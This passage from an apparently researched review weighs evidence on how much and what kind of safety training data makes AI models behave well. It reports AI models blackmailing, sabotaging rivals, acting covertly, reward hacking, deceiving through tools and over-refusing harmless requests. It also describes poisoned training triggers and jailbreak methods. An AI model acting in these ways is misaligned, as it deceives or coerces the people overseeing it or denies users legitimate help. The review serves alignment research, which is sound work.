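Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains produced more general misalignment than the combined effect of the separate domains could explain. One possible reason is that a split character, reckless only about medicine, wouldn't also give reckless financial advice, so varied data makes a generally reckless character a more likely explanation.

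Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned model's answers were less malicious on more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure comes from the network layer with the strongest correlation, so it overstates the typical strength, although the pattern appeared in many layers. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning bad medical advice into code with the same content, cut misalignment by about half. Models merely told to play an evil character showed no such dependence on distance.

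These results are evidence against a wholesale change of character and fit a weaker version of the account, in which training changes the likelihood of a behavior most in settings like those used in training, and less as settings differ more. If safety data works the same way, a small share will help most in conversations similar to those it contains, and less when the format changes, even if the subject stays the same.

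### Whether judging is easier than acting

The persona account explains how good conduct could spread. Beren Millidge gives a reason to expect it to spread further than skill does, the opposite of what the case for wide coverage assumes. Nate Soares had written in *A central AI alignment problem* that one of the field's central difficulties is that capabilities generalise better than alignment (roughly, a model's tendency to act on the values its developers intended). Soares expects some AI system eventually to become competent far outside its training, while its alignment fails to keep up.

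Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, treats alignment as largely an ability to judge outcomes and capability as an ability to bring them about. He thinks judging is easier. He starts with the reward model, which scores a language model's answers during some kinds of RL. It is often just a small network attached to a much larger one, and developers spend comparatively little effort training it. Language models are also about as good as people at judging whether actions are ethical, because people write about their values constantly.

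Millidge adds an argument from the theory of computation, where checking a proof is much easier than finding one. He expects that recognising a good outcome is likewise much easier than finding a way to reach it. Uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging outcomes. A system that can't tell whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and usually do fine, whereas a system that doesn't know how to reach a goal has to explore. He also notes that people rarely mistake a bad situation for a good one but often fail to get what they want. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can obtain it.

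If Millidge is right, a model can already judge which outcomes are bad, and safety data only has to make it act on those judgements. That might not take many examples.

This last step is the contentious one. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts that "acting smart" carries over to new situations because training favours simple solutions, but denies that this bias helps aligned behaviour carry over as well. On that view, confusion about what supervisors want isn't the main obstacle. The Claude 4 models that blackmailed an engineer in tests would almost certainly have called blackmail wrong if asked. Millidge writes that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the part of an agent that acts without explicit planning. He also concedes that a strong model trained directly against a weaker reward model may find the reward model's errors.

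Two of his reasons are weaker than they look. A model that assumes the worst whenever it is unsure will refuse many harmless requests. And judging is easy only when the harm is visible. Finding a security hole in a program, for example, can take more skill than writing the program.

### Good conduct from a single category

If bad conduct can spread from one narrow task, good conduct should be able to as well. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. They fine-tuned it on 500 helpfulness examples and 500 safety demonstrations from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed examples that overlapped with a second category, which they held out for testing. The resulting models were safer than the original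 on both a general set of harmful requests and the held-out category.

The demonstrations make up half of the examples here, so the experiment shows that narrow safety data can have a wide effect, but not that a small share of safety data is enough. A model that starts with no safety training is also fairly easy to improve. A model that had only learned to refuse anything unpleasant would do better on a test of harmful requests.

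### OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment

The strongest evidence for a small share comes from a much larger experiment, in which Jagadeesh and colleagues inserted safety data into a realistic RL run. They chose fifteen traits and combined them with twelve domains, including law, education, mathematics, creative writing and national security. Some of the traits are familiar from work on AI safety, such as truthfulness and *corrigibility* (staying open to correction and shutdown). Others are closer to good working habits, such as giving a lot of practical value in a short answer.

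A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one trait and one domain. It was instructed to create realistic situations with conflicting interests, pressure or uncertain facts, where neither simply helping nor refusing outright would be good enough. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before an important visit in 50 minutes. The change would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. The scoring guide gives credit for a workaround, or for an update limited to a few robots on their chargers, with clear conditions for stopping.

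When these conversations made up 5% of the RL compute, the average score on new conversations testing seven of the trained traits was 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline trained with the same amount of compute.

Other teams had built the more important tests for other purposes, with different formats and grading methods. The model trained on the traits beat the baseline on 44 of these 53 tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for running so many tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant, and the other 20 tests showed no clear difference. The model was less deceptive when using tools, for example, although the safety data didn't specifically train good conduct with tools.

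In that test of deceptive tool use, a 5% share of safety data clearly reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour, from 91.3% to 67.8%, but the model was still often deceptive in how it used its tools.

Three further runs help to explain the gains:

- In the health-only run, with safety data from no other domain, the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. On programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.
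- Another run left out all conversations about health and science. The model still improved on tests of health and mental health, including some that use marking criteria written by physicians.
- A control run kept the same varied conversations but rewarded generic helpfulness and obedience to instructions. It produced no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven of them.

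The health-only result is the hardest to explain with the coverage argument, because good conduct carried over from medical conversations to programming. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that this surprised them.

The control run contained exactly as many conversations about difficult situations as the successful run, but without the right reward they had no measurable effect. In RL, then, a safety example consists of a prompt and a way of scoring the answer, and most of the effect here came from the scoring. Some of the benefit may have come from more precise grading, because the criteria for the traits were specific to each conversation while the helpfulness reward was generic. A control with equally detailed criteria for usefulness would settle whether it did.

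The error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs, so they alone can't rule out that two runs differed by chance. But the control run serves as a second baseline, and it scored about the same as the first. Since the gains also recurred in three separate runs, chance is an unlikely explanation for them.

Finally, the trained disposition was harder to override. Jagadeesh and colleagues prefaced health questions with instructions to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally. The researchers suggest that training can vary in how deeply it entrenches a persona, and a separate test with harmful fine-tuning gives this some preliminary support.

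### The cost in refusals and skill

The model trained on the traits refused more often in everyday chat, where full or partial refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The rate is still low, but the increase amounts to 12,000 more refusals per million conversations. Some everyday requests call for caution, so the figures don't show how many of these were over-refusals.

When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 alignment tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made this comparison to check whether the better scores came from refusals, which had risen from 13.2% to 23.9% on these tests.

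However, seven of those 20 tests measure traits the model was trained on. The average gain on the other 13 is 0.061. With refusals excluded, the score on a test for scheming hardly changed (0.549 against 0.551), and the score on a test for deception in the model's written reasoning fell by 0.003. Most of the model's gain on those two tests may therefore have come from refusing to take part. Refusing can be the right response to an invitation to scheme, and excluding refusals may also remove the cases where the training helped most. Still, a model that refuses is less useful than one that does the task honestly.

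Skill didn't suffer on any of the four tests that the researchers report:

| Test | Baseline | Trained on traits |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The gains in science and software engineering are statistically significant, and the other two are not. Oddly, replacing capability examples with conversations about good conduct improved programming by seven points. Some of the traits may partly explain this, because they involve taking charge of an unclear task and exploring several options before choosing one. A model that cheats less may also solve more problems properly. Either way, capability examples and safety data overlap more than a budget that separates them suggests.

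### What a varied 5% can show

The tests used new subjects, formats and grading, but often measured the same qualities that training had rewarded. For example, testing a model for deception in programming after rewarding it for truthfulness in medical conversations changes the topic but still measures truthfulness. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and consider it part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies underlie many kinds of good behaviour. Their separate comparison of alignment scores across models found only weak correlations, so there can't be just one such tendency. A stricter experiment would train on a single trait, such as truthfulness, and test a distant one, such as protecting the weaker party in a dispute.

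Most of the runs also combined a small share with wide coverage. Fifteen traits in twelve domains give 180 combinations before any variation in the details, so an advocate of wide coverage could credit the main result to variety. Only the health-only run tested a small share without covering many domains, and even its data may have varied in everything except subject. That run supports the claim that safety data needn't cover every domain, but it isn't evidence that a thousand near-identical refusals would be enough.

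The experiments also don't show that 5% is the right number. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared it with none, so 1% might have produced the same gains, and 20% might have produced much larger ones. The 5% was also added to whatever earlier training and the standard mixture already taught the model about good conduct, so it isn't an estimate of the total safety share a model needs.

### When other data pulls the other way

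The analogy with emergent misalignment is also imperfect, because those models trained almost entirely on bad examples, whereas a developer's safety data is a small part of a large mixture. *Narrow finetuning is different* argues that narrow training leaves most of a model's behaviour unconstrained, so strange changes such as emergent misalignment can appear that a broader mixture would prevent. Narrow training can also make a concept so prominent that it appears in irrelevant contexts. The post concedes that post-training at leading laboratories is probably much narrower than pretraining, so the difference is one of degree.

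In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when it was instructed to format its answers as Python strings, as in the code data, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mix. Some misalignment appeared under those instructions even with 5% insecure code.

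In another experiment, the training recipes contained poison only when they involved fish. The resulting model behaved normally until a question mentioned fishing or the sea. The Bayesian calculation left out split characters like this one, which a model learns readily when the rest of the data contradicts a character that behaves badly everywhere.

A small share of safety data could fail in the same way, producing a model that is careful only in conversations resembling its safety training. The health-only run suggests that this didn't happen at OpenAI, at least not completely. One likely reason is that solving a maths problem correctly doesn't contradict a careful and honest character, whereas the ordinary conversations in the Dubiński experiments showed the assistant behaving well, which directly contradicted a malicious one. Good conduct may therefore survive dilution better than bad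 conduct, as long as the capability tasks don't reward cheating or harm.

Where capability and alignment conflict, 5% safety data may be too little. *Selective Generalization* reports a consistent trade-off between the two and finds that adding alignment data to the mixture isn't enough by itself. The kind of data matters too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about aligned AI changed behaviour on tests that resembled those documents, but not on more realistic tests with chats and agents.

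## The case that explanations and documents teach more than demonstrations

Whether a small share of safety data is enough seems to depend on what the data contains. The argument for adding explanations to demonstrations is that a demonstration alone fits many rules, and a model may learn any of them.

Suppose a transcript shows an AI agent that could sabotage a rival system but leaves it alone. The agent might be following the rule "don't sabotage anyone", but it would have acted the same way under "stick to the assigned task", "don't touch other systems" or "behave well when the situation looks like a trap". These rules lead to different actions only in other situations, such as when the assigned task is itself harmful.

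More transcripts of the same kind don't help, because all four rules predict the same action and the likelihood ratio is always 1. But suppose the agent also explains that sabotage would deceive the people choosing between the two systems. If an agent that objects to deception is ten times as likely to write this as one that merely sticks to its task, a single transcript multiplies the odds by ten.

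Developers can also remove the ambiguity by choosing better demonstrations, as in CoinRun, but only if they know which rules to distinguish. Explanation is most attractive when they can't list the wrong rules a model might learn.

### Correct actions in scenarios like the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to stop the Claude 4 models from misbehaving in honeypot evaluations by training on scenarios much like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these scenarios, each about an assistant that has a strong goal and notices an unethical way to reach it. For example, an assistant that assesses damaged ship propellers is about to compete with a system called NeptunAI for all the repair work in its region, and emails from staff suggest sabotaging NeptunAI.

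The researchers sampled responses to these scenarios and used a language model to discard any in which the assistant took the misaligned action. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens. Every transcript showed the right action in a situation close to the test, but the rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three honeypot evaluations (for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime). Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's reward model worked even less well, and Kutasov and colleagues think this was because the model was bad at scoring such situations at the time.

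The researchers then generated new responses with an extra paragraph in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The best version described an assistant that admits uncertainty, strongly opposes deception, argues openly against unjust rules and leaves the final decision to humans. They deleted the paragraph before training, so the training data included the responses but not the instruction behind them. Again they kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This time the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the data from roughly 29 million tokens to 85 million.

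In the published examples, the assistant refuses with or without the added paragraph. Without it, the propeller assistant mostly discusses its goals and the danger of letting NeptunAI win, then rejects sabotage in two sentences. With it, an assistant in a different scenario first considers its obligations. It notes that changing performance data would be falsification and that its employer is judging it by an unfair measure, then decides to raise the problem through proper channels.

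This contrast may help to explain why the first dataset did so little. Much of the propeller response is reasoning about why the assistant needs to beat its rival, and similar reasoning leads other models to blackmail. Training on such text rewards the right conclusion, but it also rehearses most of the argument for the wrong one. Kutasov and colleagues don't make this argument themselves, and a single pair of examples can't establish it. (They turned off the models' extended thinking in these experiments, so "reasoning" here means the explanation in the visible answer.)

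One of their results suggests that something besides explanations also mattered. The misalignment rate fell further when they trained the model on well-behaved responses preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. The instruction makes the demonstration more informative, even though it gives no reasons for good conduct. An assistant that behaves well after being told to be ruthless can't just be doing what its instructions say, so the example rules out blind obedience as the rule to learn.

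### Advice to people facing dilemmas

Training a model on imitations of a test may teach it only to pass that test, so Kutasov and colleagues turned to the "difficult advice" dataset, in which only the user faces a dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios.

| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
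|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypot scenarios, correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot scenarios, actions with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

In an example that the researchers picked at random, the user is responsible for cybersecurity at a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, a rule adopted after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now move faster than the approval process, and the user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number and explains that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should decide. It then suggests ways to respond faster without giving the software more authority, such as approving plans for particular kinds of attack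 in advance. If this conversation is typical in length, the whole dataset contains only about 2,500 conversations.

The examples draw heavily on Claude's constitution, a document by Anthropic that, according to *Claude's new constitution*, explains the values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into smaller sections.
2. Invent scenarios in which a user wants help with a hard problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
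3. Draft the system prompt and the user's message.
4. Review the draft and rewrite it to be more realistic. Drafts often had users who introduced themselves by name or gave far more background than a real person would.
5. Generate a first response, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show the conversation and the relevant section of the constitution to a new instance of Claude, which rewrites the response to fit that section more closely.

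Kutasov and colleagues repeated the experiment without some of these steps. Leaving out step 4 raised the rate of misaligned actions to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated alignment assessment, where training on honeypot scenarios had not improved results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in tests but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

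### What changed along with the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues conclude from these experiments that the reasons matter more than the actions. The data supports the slightly weaker claim that better responses matter a great deal even when the action stays the same. Responses with more ethical reasoning may also be longer, more careful and better suited to the situation, and any of these differences could have helped. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the gap.

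The 19% result shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of explanation. Even without step 6, the assistant wrote its advice under an instruction to follow the constitution, and it presumably gave some reasons, because advice about a dilemma is hard to write without them. Yet that advice was nearly useless as training data, so merely including an explanation wasn't enough. The rewrite could have changed the reasons, the recommendation or the tone.

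A cleaner experiment would keep the action and the length fixed and change only the kind of reason. One set of responses could reject sabotage because it deceives people, and the other because it would probably fail or be discovered. If both sets worked equally well, the benefit would have come from deliberation in general, or just from longer answers. If only the first set worked, the case for teaching principles would be much stronger.

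The evidence also comes from one company, which wrote the constitution, the training data and most of the tests. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, Haiku and Sonnet, and have no systematic evidence on how the effect varies with model size. They have used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and report improvements, but they also changed other parts of the training during that time.

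### Documents about a constitution

The success of the advice data, which gave examples of ethical reasoning, suggested that teaching the model the whole constitution might work even better. Kutasov and colleagues used SDF to do this before any chat training. They hoped the documents would give the model a detailed picture of Claude's character, so that later fine-tuning on a few of its traits would bring out the others.

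To get enough variety, the researchers had Claude list about a hundred types of document and divide each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Claude then wrote several documents for each subtype, rewrote them and scored them against the constitution. Some of the documents criticise the constitution, as real web pages would, but none may show Claude breaking it. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution.

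The researchers also used fiction. In an early experiment, 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced misaligned actions, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, showed characters setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Narration can describe why a character acts, including thoughts the character never says aloud. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

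Training on a large set of documents, with an emphasis on stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the reduction lasted through further RL on harmlessness tasks. In separate runs that varied the amount of data, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens.

Per token, the documents look far less effective than the advice data, which needed only 3 million tokens to bring misaligned actions down to about 1%. But the comparison isn't fair, because the advice experiments began with Claude Sonnet 4, a finished model, while the document experiments began with a base model that was later given only a small amount of generic chat training. The experiments also used different tests. Still, the gap is large enough that explanations and documents should count as separate proposals, and the evidence for explanations is stronger.

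### The same content as documents and as chat

Kutasov and colleagues also compared formats by turning each document into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with a lightly rephrased version of the text. They then trained separate models on the documents and on the conversations. The document-trained models recalled the constitution better and produced fewer made-up details about it. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

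Their explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents during pretraining and learns from chat data mainly how to use that knowledge. A model trained on an assistant's statements about an unfamiliar constitution might learn the facts, but it might instead learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about it.

However, this experiment measured the models' knowledge of the constitution and their statements about it, so it doesn't show that documents improve conduct more than chat does. Neither format contained demonstrations in the usual sense, since even the conversations described the assistant's values without showing it act on them.

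Some evidence suggests that the knowledge affects behavior. Across many experimental models, those that gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values also blackmailed less. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved both scores independently. The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", so they had learned some of the constitution as facts about Claude without adopting it themselves. This difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

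Factual knowledge from documents can influence behaviour. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then tested whether the models applied these beliefs in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The models generally acted on the false claims, even though these tasks looked nothing like the training documents. The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

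An outside comparison of the two formats strongly favored documents, but the result is unreliable. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an 8-billion-parameter model to show compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test after training on documents and 40% after training on questions and answers. However, the documents contained 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers (5.12 million versus 0.19 million), and their advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

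Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that scores varied with which model wrote the training documents. They had three models write from identical templates, and training on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's documents gave a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. Some of these scores come from single training runs, but the differences suggest that an experiment meant to compare formats could easily end up measuring writing quality.

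### Whether documents settle what demonstrations leave open

Tice and colleagues provide better outside support for documents. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using synthetic texts about AIs that behave well for about 1% of the tokens. Before any chat training, the resulting model chose the misaligned option in 9% of the test questions that had matching documents, compared with 45% for a model trained without the synthetic texts. On questions without matching documents, the rates were 6% and 40%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data helped less, with rates of 31% and 22% on the two sets of questions.

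Picking one of two written options is much easier than resisting temptation during a long task. The texts also describe both what the AI did and why it avoided the alternative, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the examples.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the argument about ambiguous demonstrations more directly. Their models act as dispatchers who choose one of five ships for a trade route. A dispatcher can pick the cheapest crew or follow a seven-clause charter, and following the charter usually costs more. One copy of a model with roughly 110 billion parameters was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. A second copy was trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Each copy was then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the cheapest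 crew was also the one the charter required.

The researchers then gave the models new cases in which the two rules conflicted. The first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time. This result is consistent with the argument for documents, since the demonstrations matched both rules and the documents determined which one each model learned.

The effect was fragile, however. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite rule, the first model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. The second model chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%. In ordinary conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

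As in CoinRun, a 2% share of examples that separated two rules had a large effect, and here it outweighed 190 million tokens of text. A developer who knows which wrong rule to worry about will probably get more from a few such demonstrations than from documents. For the same reason, a few capability examples that reward the wrong motive could undo the documents' effect.

The remaining use for documents is in situations that no one has demonstrated, which Baines and colleagues also tested. They demonstrated five of the charter's clauses and left the other two to the documents. In the largest model, compliance with those two rose from 19% without the charter documents to 53% with them. In a model with 27 billion parameters, it rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of the two clauses in action with the same amount of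 general description, so part of what the documents taught came from demonstrations inside them. This fits the view of Kutasov and colleagues that principles and demonstrations work best together.

The charter belongs to an invented world, so a model has nothing to connect it with. Anthropic's constitution relies on ideas such as honesty and harm, which appear very often in pretraining data, so training on it may generalise better. Baines and colleagues also note that their methods may differ from those the leading companies currently use.

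Existing associations can work against documents as well. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, which in their experiments meant passing a programming test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of solving the problem. Learning to do this through RL can cause emergent misalignment. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe the practice favourably, even when challenged. But after RL had taught it to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the others.

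Telling the model much the same thing in its instructions during RL did prevent the wider misalignment. Documents could also create a new link, for example between reward hacking and a particular ethical stance. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents failed because they had to override the model's existing association between cheating and bad character. They also describe an earlier study by Khursheed and colleagues in which adding SDF to chat training on a constitution did not improve alignment.

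The difference between adding and overriding also matters for Anthropic's stories, because they have to counter what the model has already learned from fiction about misbehaving AIs. The remaining 19% blackmail rate suggests that the stories weakened the model's association between AI and misbehavior but didn't remove it.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) had already argued for teaching principles directly. It said that earlier safety training used written rules only to label examples, so the model had to infer the rules from the examples. OpenAI thought this wasted data and left the model with poorly defined boundaries.

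OpenAI's alternative starts with a reasoning model that has had helpfulness training but no safety data. OpenAI puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt, and a model writes its reasoning and an answer to a risky request. A second model, also given the policy, filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes on the filtered examples, so the model has to learn to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, RL rewards answers that comply with the policy.

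In one example, a user sends a coded message asking how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes it, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1, its first model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused harmless requests less often. But o1 also differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides its safety data.

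OpenAI created its training data much as Anthropic later did, using an instruction to guide each response and then removing the instruction. The main difference is that OpenAI trained its model on the reasoning before the answer, while Kutasov and colleagues trained only on the answer. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) combines training on documents and answers. It trains an open 20-billion-parameter model on documents about a constitution, then on answers written with the constitution in view, and then with RL.

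A later experiment is a better test of generalisation. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) targets covert action, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The models, o3 and o4-mini, learned a short set of rules that ban covert action and deception and require the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert someone when it can't comply. Apollo Research ran most of the tests, and its *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes the training environments as narrow. They covered only one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules.

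The 26 tests covered much more, including sabotage and deliberately poor performance, in settings from software engineering to company offices. Other researchers had built the tests independently of the training environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The improvement was smaller, from 31.4% to 14.2%, on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, where a typical deception is to claim that unfinished work is done. OpenAI measured those conversations differently and doesn't fully understand the difference in results.

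A written rule can state how far it applies, which no single example can do. One of OpenAI's rules requires the model to follow the others in unfamiliar situations. This may partly explain why such narrow training had such wide effects, but the before-and-after figures don't separate the effect of the rules from that of practice in the environments. Knowing a rule also isn't always enough. Among the failures that remained, Apollo Research found rare cases in which a model never considered the rules, and others in which it discussed them and acted covertly anyway.

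### Long rules, short principles and bare refusals

Even if explanations help, more detailed explanations may not help more. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of responding to the same 500 harmful requests in two 8-billion-parameter models. In the first, the model simply refused. In the second, it reasoned from detailed rules for the relevant kind of harm before answering. In the third, it reasoned from a brief principle and a few example cases.

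They then disguised harmful requests with two automated methods, PAIR and PAP, and measured how often the models complied:

| Training data | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Bare refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Short principle with cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

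Cases beat detailed rules in all four columns, though by only about a percentage point in one. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list of rules makes a model look for matches, so it overlooks harms not on the list and reacts to alarming words in harmless requests. They observed something like this when they gave models the rules as instructions. For example, a model could refuse a question about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company.

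Bare refusals gave the most protection in three of the four columns, but they also made the models refuse many harmless requests. Reasoning from cases preserved much more of the models' helpfulness. A model can refuse more often without understanding any reasons. Reasons help when it has to tell similar requests apart, such as an attack on a real website and a class exercise that attacks a site the teacher built.

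Whether rules or cases work better may also depend on the model. Jin and colleagues worked with small open models that are weak at reasoning, and such models may struggle to apply a long policy that o1 could handle. A more capable model might benefit more from detailed rules and need fewer cases to infer what a short principle implies.

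## How the share of safety data changes safety, refusals and skill

Jin and colleagues found that bare refusals protected models well but made them turn down harmless requests. The same trade-off appears when a developer keeps the kind of safety data fixed and changes only the amount. To find out how much is enough, one can train several copies of a model with different safety shares, s, and plot three curves:

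- harmful compliance, h(s), the fraction of harmful test requests that the model carries out
- over-refusal, r(s), the fraction of harmless test requests that it refuses
- task skill, k(s), its score on tests that have nothing to do with safety, such as mathematics

A developer can change s by adding safety demonstrations to a fixed set of capability examples, or by adding capability examples to a fixed set of safety demonstrations. Only the first method changes the number of safety demonstrations in the training data, so results from the two designs aren't directly comparable.

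### The early results

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used the first design in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations to 20,000 general instructions with answers, so the demonstrations made up 0.5% to 9% of the examples. The harmful requests in the demonstrations came from a collection of attempts to provoke an AI system, and GPT-3.5 wrote the safe replies, most of them refusals.

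Without safety data, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Its answers became less harmful with as few as 100 safety demonstrations, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to improve safety substantially. This result is the source of the often-repeated figure of about 3% safety data. The model's skill hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, it scored 77.16% with no safety data and 77.09% with 2,000 demonstrations.

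Over-refusal did change. With 2,000 safety demonstrations, the model responded to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts as though they were unsafe. These prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", only sound dangerous.

In the same year, Meta ran a larger test, described in *Llama 2* (2023). The team kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. Safety data made up 10% of the mixture when the team used all of it, and about 0.1% when they used 1% of it. As the amount grew, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed the same, although both scores came from Meta's own reward models.

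Meta also measured refusals on two sets of harmless prompts. On ordinary prompts, the rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack" (a sweet), it rose from 15% to 27%. The measured rise in over-refusal therefore depends heavily on which harmless prompts a developer tests, and testing only ordinary ones can hide most of it.

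Later work mostly supports the finding that a small amount of safety data makes a model much safer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) still gives the rule of thumb that training data with about 5% refusals produces safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Later studies give less support to the finding that adding safety data leaves skill unchanged. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) mixed 4,000 safety demonstrations with between 4,000 and 20,000 general examples, so the safety share ranged from 17% to 50%. Larger shares made the models safer but less capable. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline in capability, and no meaningful further gain in immediate safety at very high shares.

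The newer experiments used larger shares of safety data than Bianchi and colleagues did, which may be enough to explain the difference. The number of weights trained may matter too. Bianchi and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whereas the mixture experiments in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* updated every weight. That paper recommends LoRA for safety training because it preserves skill.

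### Why returns diminish

Harmful requests come in a few common kinds and many rare ones. Suppose that half of them belong to ten common kinds, each making up 5% of the total, and the other half to 1,000 rare kinds, each making up 0.05%. Suppose also that a model learns to refuse a kind of request after seeing one example of it. The chance that n randomly chosen examples include none of a kind with frequency f is (1 − f)ⁿ.

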